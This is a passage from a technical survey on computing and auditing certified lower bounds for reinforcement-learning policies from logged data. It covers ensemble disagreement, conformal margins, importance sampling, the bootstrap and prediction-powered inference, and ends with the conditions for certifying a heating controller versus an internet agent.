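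Here $L$ is the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the mathematical model, the simulator's average outcome and the fitted function. The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of the next state is at most $M$ and the simulator runs $N$ times at each point, the chance of error is at most $M/(\delta_1^2N)+2M/(\delta_2^2N)$ per coordinate.

In one test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers used $\epsilon=0.017$, 441 inputs and 1,000 runs at each sampled point, and they report a guarantee of 95.95% for all three coordinates together. The new controller, which allows for the gap, had no collisions in 1,000 runs, whereas an earlier controller that treated the simulator as deterministic collided in 44 of 1,000. For a pendulum, they report a guarantee of 93.8%.

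The guarantee is too weak for a certificate. Chebyshev's inequality applies to one state and input at a time, and the proof doesn't add up the chances of error over the sampled points. The chance stated for one tolerance is 0.28%, which would add up to 280% over 1,000 points. The published numbers also don't fit the formula. With a variance limit of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, the formula gives 7% instead of 0.28%, so one of those three values may be misprinted.

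The researchers also estimate the variance limit and the Lipschitz constants from data. They multiply the variance by a safety factor, such as 10. They see no problem with estimating the Lipschitz constants from data, but a finite sample can't confirm these constants, just as it can't confirm a bound on the RKHS norm.

To bound return, an evaluator would also need a separate limit on the random variation, because $\gamma$ limits only the error in the average next state. If half of all runs hit an obstacle on the left and half hit one on the right, the average path may pass safely between them. The margins are also wide. The robot can move at most 0.01 units per step, but the published margin for its position is about 0.11. In a pessimistic model, an adversary with that margin could push the robot backwards faster than it can drive forwards.

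Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality, and they leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

### Disagreement among neural networks

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that MOPO did not specify a provably correct penalty. In practice, MOPO, like MOReL, relies on the uncertainty of several neural networks trained on the same log.

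The networks differ only because they start from different random weights and, in some methods, train on different random samples of the log. Their disagreement shows how much the prediction depends on these random choices. It is often large where data are missing, because nothing there constrains their predictions. But the networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. For example, a heat pump might lose half its output below −8 degrees, while the log contains no day colder than −5. Five networks may all extend the trend from the milder days and make nearly the same wrong prediction for days below −8.

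Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such estimates track the true error on two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a hopper. They first trained models on one log and tested them on logs from other policies. They then trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each of their simulated steps in the true simulator. This second test covers the errors that matter most for a certificate, because an optimiser has sought them out. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimate puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if the two are unrelated:

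| Estimate | Cheetah, other logs | Cheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other logs | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Two other estimates, which depend on the exact shape of the predicted distributions, did much worse, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.50. All three estimates in the table are informative about the error, but on the cheetah they are much less so when a policy exploits the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that penalties still need to detect such errors better. They also found that successful penalties can indicate high certainty far from the data. That is reasonable where the model happens to generalise well, but it means that low disagreement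 is not evidence that the data cover a region.

Newer tests give mixed results on whether disagreement between models reveals unfamiliar inputs. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on logs from several versions of a task and measured their disagreement on versions outside the range of the logs. It was about 13 times as large for a hopper with altered friction and four times as large for a cheetah with a different target speed. These figures are variances, so the standard deviations were only about 3.6 and 2 times as large. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, networks disagreed about 10 times as much about the reward of an action missing from the log as about that of a recorded one. But *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that ensembles of dynamics models often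 classify unfamiliar actions as familiar, which it attributes to the ensembles failing to separate a lack of knowledge from randomness in the environment.

A large increase in disagreement is a useful warning, but a certificate requires the increase to be large enough to bound the model's error. Rank correlation doesn't measure this, because it stays the same when every estimate is divided by 100.

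### The right order and the wrong size

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests both the ranking and the size of a model's error estimates. The model, a published one of a four-legged robot, combines five networks and uses their disagreement as a penalty, as MOPO-style methods do. The data consist of ten 20-second episodes. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation of the ensemble, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the ensemble's standard deviation would be about 17 times too small.

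Part of the shortfall comes from how the model simulates. At each step, it averages the five networks' predictions and gives all five this average as their next input. Errors accumulate over the run, but the networks' predictions never drift apart. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The five networks also share most of their internal layers, and a mistake in those layers can't make their predictions differ.

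Only the error of a single step matters for a penalty like MOPO's, so the figure at 100 steps overstates the problem. But in every ensemble Singh measured, even the one-step error was larger than the disagreement implied.

The spread that each network predicts for itself was no better. During training, the code draws a prediction $\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and compares it with the true outcome $y$. The average squared error is

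$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu+\sigma z-y)^2\big]=(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the data are. Training therefore pushes the predicted spread towards zero. The published method doesn't use this spread in its penalty, but a method that did would deduct almost nothing.

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) questions whether ensembles are necessary. It uses a single model that predicts the next state one coordinate at a time, with each prediction depending on the earlier coordinates, so the model can learn that two coordinates always move together. This model gave better policies than ensembles on standard tasks, and the paper concludes that single-step calibration is important for this. But good calibration on test data from the log doesn't show that the margins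 hold in the states a new policy reaches.

### Recalibration on held-out data

If the margins are the wrong size, an evaluator can rescale them, as Rothfuss and colleagues do for HAMBO's neural networks. The evaluator sets aside part of the log, divides each of the model's errors on that part by the predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, and finds the factor that covers the desired share of the errors. If 95% of the errors lie within $6\sigma$, the margin becomes $6\sigma$.

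Singh tested a version with a separate factor for each number of steps ahead, fitted on nine episodes and checked on the tenth. It restored the coverage at one standard deviation but not at two. One factor per number of steps can't correct the shape of the error distribution, and large errors, which a certificate depends on, remained more common than in a normal distribution. On episodes not used in a model's training, the evidence was mixed even at one standard deviation.

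Rescaling also leaves the order of the estimates unchanged. In the heat-pump example, the networks agree closely on a very cold day, so multiplying their disagreement by a factor fitted on milder days still gives a margin that is far too small.

### An accurate model with a wrong value estimate

A bound on the model's error is not enough if the evaluator cuts the simulated runs short. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which reduced the model error and the penalties for it to zero. Methods that rely on these penalties then failed completely in most of the environments tested.

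These methods simulate only a few steps and add a learned estimate of the return from the last state. Some states occur only at the end of simulated runs, so training uses their values to update earlier states but never corrects them. An overestimate in these values can therefore spread to other states. With runs of 5 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, about 95% of any error in the final value carries over to the predicted return.

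Zhu and colleagues require a separate limit on the error of the final value if a run stops early. An evaluator who simulates complete episodes doesn't need this limit. So a policy's failure after training with accurate dynamics isn't evidence against the lower bound, but a limit on single-step error doesn't certify a value function learned from short runs.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets the size of a margin without assuming that errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose a heating model predicts a margin for each day's largest temperature error. For each of 99 past days not used in training, the evaluator subtracts the predicted margin from the true error. The conformal margin for a new day is its predicted margin plus the 95th smallest of these differences, or 0 if that sum is negative. The new day's error exceeds the conformal margin with probability at most 5%.

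The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 days is equally likely. The new day's excess is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the five largest with probability 5%. In general, with $n$ past cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the evaluator adds the $k$-th smallest excess, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 cases, since the margin is infinite with fewer.

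The model can be arbitrarily bad, since a worse model only widens the margin. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration because the scale of ensemble disagreement varies across tasks, but it applies the margins to value functions rather than dynamics.

Exchangeability is a strong condition. Successive quarter-hours of one day aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so the evaluator has to treat whole days as cases. More seriously, the old thermostat controlled the heating on the past days. A policy that heats before dawn produces different data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

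Even with exchangeable cases, the 5% is an average over all cases. Suppose a delivery robot took the shortcut on 1% of its logged trips. Margins that fail only on shortcut trips would have 99% coverage, yet they would fail every time for a policy that always takes the shortcut. Optimising the policy makes such failures more likely, because it favours states in which the margins are too small. HAMBO's proof, like those of MOReL and MOPO, requires an error limit that holds in all the relevant states at once.

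The chances of error also add up over an episode. If a margin holds with 95% probability at each of 96 steps and the failures are independent, the probability that it holds at all 96 is only 0.7%. To guarantee 95% for the whole day by adding up the chances of error, the evaluator can allow an error rate of at most about 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,919 exchangeable cases.

An evaluator can calibrate separately within groups chosen in advance, such as shortcuts and ordinary trips. The 95% guarantee then holds on average within each group, and each group needs at least 19 cases. If every state-action pair were its own group, the evaluator would again need records of every pair, as with counting.

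Conformal margins also cover only the quantity that the evaluator measured. The log contains one next state for each transition, so the evaluator can measure how far that state was from the prediction, but not the total variation between the true and predicted distributions. Zhu and colleagues warn that covering the measured error limits the error in the estimated return only if a proof connects the two.

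They apply the method to whole decisions instead. Each case is a proposed change of policy, and its error is the difference between the predicted and the true improvement. This avoids adding up errors over steps, but the evaluator must know the true improvement, or a reliable upper limit on the error, for many past proposals from the same source. The guarantee again holds only on average over all proposals, including rejected ones. If the allowed error rate is 5% and only 10% of proposals pass, up to half of those that pass may be harmful.

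The table compares the methods. All of them also assume that the environment stays the same after the data were collected.

| Method | Main assumption | What the evaluator can test | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Finitely many states, independent next states for each pair | The number of records for each pair | That the recorded state includes everything relevant |
| Gaussian-process margins | A function in the kernel's space with a known norm bound | Whether the data contradict the bound | That the true norm isn't larger |
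| Simulation-gap functions | Known limits on variance and Lipschitz constants | The average gap at sampled points | The constants, and that the simulator matches reality |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks disagree wherever they are wrong | Correlation and coverage on held-out data | The size of errors where the new policy goes |
| Recalibrated disagreement | The same factor applies to new states | Coverage on further held-out data | That the factor carries over to the new policy |
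| Conformal margins | Past and new cases are exchangeable | Average coverage on further cases from the same source | That new cases come from that source, and coverage in any single state |

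## Choosing a policy with the bound and checking it against real outcomes

Once an evaluator can compute a lower bound, a developer will usually want one for many policies and will deploy the policy with the highest bound. The validity of that policy's bound then depends on whether the confidence level applies to one policy or to all of them at once.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose 100 heating policies all have a true return of −6 euros a day, and each estimate of that return has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 euro. The highest estimate will be about −3.5 euros on average, which is too high, as with the 20 actions in the example of Jin and colleagues' spurious correlation. This selection bias matters less if the policies' true returns differ by much more than the errors.

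Lower bounds for individual policies have the same problem. A 95% bound here is the estimate minus 1.64 euros. The chance that at least one of the 100 bounds is too high is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If any bound is too high, the highest one is, because all the policies are equally good. The developer's "95%" bound is therefore almost certainly wrong.

If the developer lists the candidates before seeing the data, the evaluator can divide the allowed chance of error among them. Each of the 100 bounds then needs 99.95% confidence, and the deduction rises from 1.64 to 3.29 euros. An optimiser has no such list because it keeps generating new policies in response to the data.

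Bounds derived from a limit on the model's error, such as those of MOReL and MOPO, don't need a list of candidate policies, because they hold for all policies at once. If the model's error exceeds the limit, many bounds may be wrong together, but the chance of this is $\delta$ however many policies the developer tries.

### Reusing one certificate

Theorem 4 of Zhu and colleagues makes this precise for a developer who keeps changing both the policy and the model. The evaluator first audits the real system by sampling $n$ next states for each state-action pair and counting how often each next state occurs. As before, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the observed frequencies $\bar P$ are within radius $a_n$ of the true probabilities for all pairs at once.

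After the audit, the developer can submit any number of requests. Request $i$ contains a learned model $\hat P_i$, a reference policy and a candidate policy. The developer may choose all three after seeing the audit and all earlier results. The evaluator limits the model's error by

$$u_i=\max_{s,a}\min\{1,\ D_{TV}(\bar P,\hat P_i)+a_n\}$$

and estimates the candidate's predicted improvement, $S_i$, from simulated runs. An allowance $\xi_i$ covers the sampling error of those runs, and may fail with probability at most $\delta_i$ given everything that happened before. With a horizon of $H$ and rewards between 0 and $R$, the evaluator accepts the candidate only if

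$$T_i=S_i-RH(H-1)\,u_i-\xi_i>0 .$$

The theorem states that the probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better than its reference is at most

$$\alpha+\sum_i\delta_i .$$

The deduction for model error is twice the one from the simulation lemma because the predictions for both policies can be wrong.

A wrong acceptance can happen only if the audit's error limit is false or a simulation allowance fails. The audit's limit concerns only the real system and the observed frequencies, so the developer's choices can't make it less likely to hold. Its chance of error, $\alpha$, therefore counts only once.

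A developer who picks the candidate with the luckiest simulation reintroduces selection bias, so the evaluator has to run fresh simulations after the choice. The errors $\delta_i$ also have to add up to a small number, and setting $\delta_i=0.01/(i(i+1))$ makes them add up to 0.01. With 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and 100,000 pairs of simulated episodes, the allowance then rises only from 0.10 for the first request to 0.17 for the 200th.

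If each accepted policy becomes the next reference, the certified improvements add up, so the final policy's return is at least the starting policy's return plus the sum of the margins $T_i$. The same audit can bound a single policy's return directly, with half the deduction for model error.

In a simulated test, one shared certificate served 200 adaptive requests with 664 queries to the real system, compared with 350,400 for separate audits. The reduction is plausible, but 664 queries are too few under the theorem's formula. The worlds in the paper's controlled tests have 16 states and four actions, so 664 queries come to about ten per state-action pair, which gives a radius of about 0.97, too wide to certify anything. The test probably audited only the few transitions that mattered or used a tighter bound.

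### Where conformal guarantees fail

A conformal margin that fails for 5% of requests on average can fail more often after selection, because the selection rule may pick exactly the cases in which the margin fails. For example, the delivery robot's margins failed only on shortcut trips, so a rule that favored those trips would raise the failure rate. A developer who looks for large predicted improvements applies a similar rule, since it favors policies whose performance is overestimated.

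If a share $p$ of requests passes, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee only that at most a fraction $(\alpha+\delta)/p$ of those requests is harmful, where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the margin and $\delta$ is the error rate of the simulated estimate. This guarantee is useless when $p$ is at most $\alpha+\delta$.

The evaluator can restore the guarantee for a pool of candidates that the developer fixes before seeing the calibration outcomes. With 100 candidates, each gets an error rate of 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 past cases. Each candidate must also be exchangeable with those cases, and a policy that an optimiser has tuned against the model usually isn't.

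### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids assumptions about the dynamics altogether. The probability of a recorded episode $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing this probability under the new policy $\pi_e$ by the one under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ cancels the starting distribution $\rho_0$ and the unknown dynamics $P$. What remains is the weight

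$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

If $G(\tau)$ is the episode's return, then

$$J(\pi_e)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau),$$

so the average of $w(\tau)G(\tau)$ over the log is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance. The behaviour policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy takes.

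The per-step weights multiply, so their product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, the weight after 20 steps is $2^{20}$, or about one million. The expected weight is always 1, so a few very large weights must be balanced by many close to 0.

The mean squared weight indicates roughly how many times more episodes the log needs than a direct trial of the new policy would. Suppose there are two actions and the behaviour policy picks each half the time:

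| New policy's action probabilities | Mean squared weight, 20 steps | Mean squared weight, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 70% and 30% | 19 | 1.5 million |
| 90% and 10% | 20,000 | $4\times10^{20}$ |
| 100% and 0% | 1 million | $8\times10^{28}$ |

Importance sampling is therefore a good choice for short episodes or for policies close to the old one.

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used importance-weighted returns to compute lower bounds with a stated confidence, a method they called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality and subtracts an amount proportional to the largest possible weighted return. With a largest weight of one million and a million recorded episodes, the amount subtracted at 95% confidence is about 1,220 times the highest possible return. If returns are never negative, the evaluator can cap the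 weights and the bound stays valid, because capping can only lower the expected value of the estimate. However, the cap reduces the influence of the episodes that most resemble the new policy's behavior.

The weights also require the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which the evaluator often has to estimate. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of errors in these estimates in a simulated inventory problem with 11 equally likely actions. The test shifted the assumed probability of ten of the actions by 0.02, about a fifth of the true value. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true return fell from 96% to 82% for one method and from 98% to 84% for another.

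### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives much tighter bounds than inequalities like Hoeffding's, but its confidence level is only approximate. The evaluator draws episodes from the log with replacement until the sample is as large as the log, then computes the estimate from that sample. After repeating this 2,000 times, the evaluator takes the 100th lowest estimate as a 95% lower bound.

Resampling treats the log as the whole population of episodes, which becomes accurate only as the log grows. Suppose a policy earns 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and the log contains 100 of its episodes. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no failures. Every resample then consists of successes, and the "95%" bound is 1, above the true average of 0.99. The bound is therefore invalid at least 37% of the time.

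The evaluator can refit a learned model to each resample and simulate the policy in each refitted model. The spread of the results, like the disagreement within an ensemble, doesn't reflect errors that all the models share.

### Training and testing in a loop

In *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) based a deployment procedure on the bootstrap. In each round, a developer collects new episodes from the existing policy and splits them into two parts. The developer adds one part to the training data for a new policy and uses the other only to compute a lower bound on that policy's return. If the bound exceeds the existing policy's average return, the new policy is ready to deploy. Otherwise, the next round begins. Because each round uses new test data, the training can't exploit errors in that data.

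The experiments tested the procedure on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and on a pendulum that must swing upright. The data came from partly trained policies that acted at random 30% of the time. Each of ten rounds used 20 episodes for training and 280 for testing on Mountain Car, and 100 for training and 400 for testing on the pendulum.

They compared three estimators. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. The model-based estimator averages simulated returns. The weighted doubly robust estimator combines a model's value estimates with importance weights that correct them. The table gives the average distance between the bound and the true return:

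| Task and training method | Weighted importance sampling | Model-based | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, imitation of the log | 28.7 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Mountain Car, double Q-learning | 49.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Pendulum, imitation of the log | 268.5 | 33.5 | 161.1 |
| Pendulum, batch-constrained Q-learning | 602.5 | 25.0 | 307.1 |

Weighted importance sampling never detected that a new policy was better than the old one. The two model-based estimators did, as early as the fourth round on Mountain Car. Both tasks have simple dynamics that a model can learn well.

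Over 40 repetitions on Mountain Car, the share of invalid bounds was within the permitted 5%, with two slight exceptions. Forty repetitions are too few to establish this rate, since a method whose bounds fail 10% of the time would still have a 22% chance of at most two failures. The risk of an invalid bound also grows with each round, because the developer repeats the loop until a bound is high enough. If each round has a 5% chance of an invalid bound, ten independent rounds have a 40% chance of at least one. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers one round at a time. Dividing the 5% among the rounds would extend it to all of them.

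They also applied the method to records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about 9% of whom died. The new policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to 19 steps. There were too few data for fresh test sets, so all 20 evaluations used the same one. The lower bound from weighted importance sampling stayed below the doctors' average result, and the model-based bound showed no improvement. The weighted doubly robust bound eventually exceeded the doctors' result. The policy's true value was unknown, so they couldn't check which estimator was right, and choosing the one with the most favourable result would be another form of selection bias.

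Medical logs also raise the problem of hidden confounding, which reweighting the recorded actions cannot remove. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the absence of hidden confounding, termed sequential exchangeability, among the conditions for interpreting logged data causally.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a few real trials of the new policy are possible, they can correct the average of many simulated ones. The method is called prediction-powered inference. With $N$ simulated trials, $n$ real ones with outcomes $Y_i$, and the simulator's prediction $f(X_i)$ for the starting conditions $X_i$ of each real trial, the estimate is

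$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big).$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 real trials it succeeds 80 times, while the simulator predicts 88 successes from the same starting conditions. Subtracting this overestimate of 8 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of $90-8=82\%$. The correction removes the simulator's bias, however large it is, if the real and simulated trials draw their starting conditions from the same distribution.

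The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If it predicts 10 of the 100 trials wrongly, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4 for the real trials alone. An approximate 95% lower bound is then 76.9% instead of 73.4%. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would rise to about 5.2 points, so it would be better to ignore the simulator.

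The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor with few real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) instead requires intervals that are valid for any finite number of real trials.

### PERRY

Mandyam and colleagues deal with the harder case in which all real episodes come from another policy. Their method, DR-PPI, fits a generative model to half of the logged episodes and simulates the new policy in it. It uses the other half to correct the average simulated return. For each real episode in that half, the correction is the importance-weighted return minus the average return of simulated episodes from the same starting state. The method then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results.

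The intervals provably reach the stated confidence as the amount of data grows, even if the generative model is wrong. In practice, large weights are also capped, and the proof doesn't account for the resulting bias.

They tested the method on inventory control, a sepsis simulator, the running cheetah and hospital records of patients who received potassium. The table compares the length of a 95% interval from plain importance sampling with that of DR-PPI. The last column gives the share of intervals that contained the true value, in 25 repetitions for the cheetah and 50 for the others:

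| Task | True value | Importance sampling | DR-PPI | Coverage of DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.5 | 1,930 | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 96% |
| Cheetah | 1,975.8 | 281.9 | 281.8 | 96% |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 98% |

The simulated data shortened the interval by a quarter on the sepsis task and hardly at all on the others. Adding simulated episodes to the log as if they were real gave far shorter intervals, for example a length of 55 for inventory, but these intervals missed the true value in all four tasks. The correction is therefore essential, but its large weights keep the intervals wide.

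A second method, CP-Gen, uses weighted conformal prediction to bound the return from a particular starting state. Its coverage was 98% for inventory, 94% for potassium and 92% for the other two tasks. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to approximating the weights, and their theorem allows for such a loss of coverage.

The potassium results are the hardest to interpret. The logged data come from patients who received lower doses, and the "new policy" is what doctors did for patients who received higher doses. The proofs assume that both policies can take the same actions, which is difficult to reconcile with groups separated by dose.

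### Video models of robots

Researchers now also test robot policies in models that generate video of what the robot's actions would cause. They mostly judge these models by how well the predicted results agree with the real ones across policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses this correlation as a key measure. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their model preserved the ranking of policies, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

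In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each with 90 real sessions. But a model could overstate every success rate by the same amount without changing the correlation or the ranking, so a high correlation doesn't make its predictions lower bounds. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes such models as useful for ranking, although predicted and real success rates don't always match.

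The errors also tend to be in the dangerous direction, overestimating performance. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, though the comparison had only five real trials per task and policy. *PlayWorld* (2026) shows how invented successes in generated video distort the predicted success rate. It used 20 real trials per policy and found a correlation of 0.88 for its own model.

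*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect against a conventional simulator on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The fitted line for the baseline models implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% gets a prediction of about 18%. The paper's model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and the average bias to 0.4. An unbiased prediction is still too high about half the time, so an evaluator would have to subtract a margin to get a lower bound.

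A margin fitted to past policies may be too small for a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Running real trials of the new policy and combining them with the simulated ones, as above, avoids this problem.

### Testing the policy directly

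The simplest way to certify a policy is to run it and count failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.99%, so 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Certifying a lower rate takes proportionally more trials without a failure, about 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

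With 300 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the average return equal to the observed average minus 7% of the possible range. Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the difference between two policies and note that the formula works for any policy, including one that plans or uses its whole history.

The trials require no assumptions about the dynamics, but they have to represent deployment. Passing 300 days of trials in spring doesn't show that a heating policy can handle a severe frost. The policy also has to stay fixed during the trials. A version with a 1% failure rate passes all 300 days with probability 4.9%, but if a developer changes the policy after each failure and starts again, the probability that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 63%.

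Testing a single policy directly usually takes far less data than auditing a model. In the earlier system with 10 states, 20 state-action pairs and episodes of 10 steps, auditing the model required nearly 1.2 million sampled transitions for a deduction of 0.5 from a maximum return of 10. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 real episodes, or 6,000 transitions, give the same deduction for one policy. Auditing the model needs less data only if the developer wants valid bounds for more than about 80 policies.

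A surrogate model is most useful when there are many candidates, or when a trial could injure someone and the developer needs some evidence before the first one. The developer can also use it to start episodes in rare conditions, such as a frost with a failing boiler, that would take years to occur in real trials, but the result is only as good as the model's error limit in those conditions. Even if the model has no certified error limit, the developer can use it to reject poor candidates without running real trials on them, as long as the final bound comes from fresh real trials.

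### Auditing a bounding method

A developer can also test the bounding method itself in an environment where the true returns can be measured. The test has to repeat the whole procedure of collecting a new log, computing bounds for many policies, and comparing them with returns measured over many episodes. Some of the policies should come from an optimiser that maximises the bound, because developers will use the bound this way.

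For testing the confidence level, the number of logs matters more than the number of policies. A thousand policies evaluated from one log share the same errors, so they amount to little more than one test. If the bound is meant to hold for all policies at once, a log counts as a failure when any policy's bound is too high. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 59 independent logs with no failures. HAMBO's published tests had five repetitions per setting.

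Evaluators should report the share of invalid bounds together with the typical gap between bound and true return, since a vacuous bound is never invalid. They also have to measure the true return accurately enough to detect violations, for which Abdelwahed and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per policy. An apparent violation smaller than the remaining measurement error does not show that the bound is invalid.

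Both figures need to be calculated separately for different horizons and for different distances from the data, measured for instance by how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. Suppose 2 of 160 bounds fail for policies close to the data and 6 of 40 fail for policies far from it. The overall failure rate is 4%, within a limit of 5%. But the rate for the distant policies is 15%, and if their true rate were 5%, six or more failures would occur only about 1.4% of the time.

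The developer has to fix all settings, such as penalty weights and thresholds, before the audit. A developer who adjusts them until the audit succeeds has to repeat it with new logs and new policies. The result still applies only to environments like the ones in the audit. A method that passes on simulated robots may fail on a system with rarer failures or hidden causes.

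## Whether such bounds can certify AI systems before deployment

A certifier who decides whether an AI system may go into use needs more than a valid bounding method. Six conditions have to hold for the particular system:

1. The policy is fixed. What runs after deployment is what the evaluator tested, including any component that can override it.
2. The operating domain is defined precisely enough that someone can tell when the system leaves it.
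3. The reward measures what matters, including harm.
4. The error bound on the model is defensible throughout the domain.
5. The certifier sets the required level of performance before anyone computes the bound.
6. Monitoring detects when an assumption fails, and a rule then withdraws the certificate and switches to a safe fallback.

The table applies these conditions to the heating controller and to a language-model agent that can use software tools and browse the open internet:

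| Condition | Heating controller | Internet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The manufacturer can freeze the software | The developer can freeze the model, instructions and tools, but not the remote services behind them |
| Operating domain | Ranges of temperature, one type of boiler | Anything a web page, an email or a user may contain |
| Reward | Energy cost, discomfort, damage to the house | Task success, while many possible harms go unmeasured |
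| Error bound | Requires a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change | Requires a limit for every text the agent may read |
| Required level | The old thermostat's average return | Depends on the task and on the worst possible harm |
| Monitoring | Sensors show when a temperature leaves its range | Dangerous text can look ordinary |

### A narrow controller

For the heating controller, the error bound is the first condition to fail. Engineers can meet the others with ordinary methods. But because temperatures are continuous, the error bound requires a limit on how sharply the dynamics change between recorded points, and engineers can't confirm that limit from the log. An engineer who knows the physics of the house may be able to defend one. The certificate is then as trustworthy as that engineer's judgement, which other engineers can check.

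The operating domain must be defined carefully even for narrow systems. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with a published robot policy that completes 98.0% of its runs on ten simulated kitchen tasks in the standard setup. When they varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects, the success rate fell to 72.6%. A certified lower bound of 95% on the success rate would be correct for the standard setup but more than 20 points too high for the varied starting positions, although the policy and the tasks are the same.

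They also built a monitor that uses camera images and joint positions to estimate whether the robot is still making progress. If it isn't, a planner briefly takes over. This raised the success rate to 81.5% in simulation, and from 40% to 60% for a different policy on a real arm. A certificate would have to cover the policy, monitor and planner together, because an intervention can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

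Such a monitor doesn't meet the sixth condition by itself, because it detects lost progress and a certifier has to know when the robot has left the domain. The researchers trained it on runs whose starting positions covered the same range as the tests, so the results don't show how it would react to an unfamiliar situation. It is also deliberately lenient for about the first three seconds of a run.

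### An agent on the open internet

The first condition the internet agent fails to meet is a specified operating domain. Nobody can list everything the agent may encounter, and some of the content may come from people who want to mislead it. Without a specified domain, the certifier can't state where the error bound has to hold or which trials would be representative.

The developer can create a domain by restricting the agent to a fixed set of tools and a sealed copy of some websites. The certificate then covers only that restricted use, and it depends on the copy being sealed, which also has to be checked. In 2026, several test environments that developers had assumed were isolated turned out not to be.

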